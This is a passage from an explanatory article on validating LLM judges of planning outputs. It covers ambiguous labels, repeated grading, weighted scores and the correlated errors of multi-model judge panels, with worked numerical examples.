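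In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot responses, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Choosing which outputs to label, instead of sampling them at random, can improve on the limit, but they found it rarely helped much.

### When a plan has no single correct label

All of these methods need a true label for each plan in the sample. Some plans don't have one, such as an itinerary that fits a request under one reasonable reading but not another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for ratings in general. Most studies use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, so a plan can get "yes", "no"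 or both.

Suppose 70 of 100 plans are clearly good or clearly bad, and the other 30 are borderline. When people must choose, they reject 24 of the borderline plans and accept 6. Judge X grades all the clear plans correctly and accepts all 30 borderline ones. Judge Y gets 10 of the clear plans wrong and rejects all 30 borderline ones.

| How people label the plans | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
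| Forced choice | 76% agreement | 84% agreement |
| Response set | 100% acceptable | 90% acceptable |

Forced choice favours judge Y, which makes real mistakes but happens to resolve doubtful cases the way people do. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choice could lead researchers to select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

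A planner's success rate is also less definite in such cases. If 50 of the 70 clear plans are good, the rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how the unclear plans are counted. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't narrow that range, because the judge's error rates also depend on how those plans are counted. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision, such as accepting an output if at least half of people would. A planning benchmark could also report both ends of the range, or remove the ambiguity by stating a missing rule, such as how to count a travel day.

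### Grading again and scoring more finely

Correcting a planning score doesn't change the verdicts on individual plans. Developers who want better verdicts often have the judge grade each plan several times, which addresses variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores for the same text could vary so much between runs that they were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". When GPT-5-mini graded the same plans repeatedly, success rates changed by several points.

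Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result more consistent, but it makes the result more accurate only for plans the judge usually grades correctly. If a judge has a 30% chance of accepting a certain invalid plan each time, the majority of 15 gradings will accept it only 5% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will accept it 95% of the time.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated grading helps, using records of agents doing command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of runs, one successful and one failed. It gave the successful run the higher score 74.7% of the time with one grading and 77.4% with 16, so the 15 extra gradings removed only about a tenth of the errors.

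They also tested a method that produces finer scores. A judge normally reports its most probable score, which led to ties 27% of the time on these tasks. Their method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives one run a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of 16, and gives another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 14. An ordinary judge would report 15 for both, while the weighted scores would be 15.4 and 14.6.

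In one example, two agents each sped up a slow database query, but only one checked on the original database that the new query gave the same results. The judge noticed the missing check but described the difference in hedged terms. In such cases, a finer score can reveal a preference that rounding hid, though it adds no information about the run. With 20 score levels, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. The judge still got more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong.

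All these tests used finished runs, which contain much more evidence than a plan, so they don't show how much the same methods would help a judge of plans.

### Why judges on a panel make the same mistakes

A panel of different models could in principle remove mistakes that one model makes every time. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel is worth roughly

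*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent judges. This measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time, and the panel 77.7%. Kohli chose the best member using the same answers, which slightly favours it. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

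Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. The test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so nine models could all choose an answer that only a narrow majority of people rejected.

The same problem appears where one response is supposed to be clearly better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety.

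| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges (RewardBench) | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but on RewardBench they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied. The mixed panel did slightly worse than the three leading models on one test and slightly better on the other, but with 300 to 400 pairs per test, both differences could be due to chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* had also found that combining judges helped less than adding examples to the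 prompt.

Shared errors also make comparisons between planners look more certain than they are. Ten judges grading 100 plans produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, 28% had a statistically significant winner only if every vote was treated as independent. Combining the votes on each plan and counting each plan once avoids this problem.

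In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing judges that recommends several of these checks. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google advises teams to grade the same output repeatedly, compare the verdicts with those of human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use a separate evaluator for each criterion. It also recommends using at least two different models, whose consensus can help teams spot problems without immediate human review.

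Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. In Kohli's first test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People who reviewed only the other 681 items would have found about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but they would have had to read two-thirds of the test. Two judges would disagree less often, so reviewers would have fewer items to read but would miss more mistakes.
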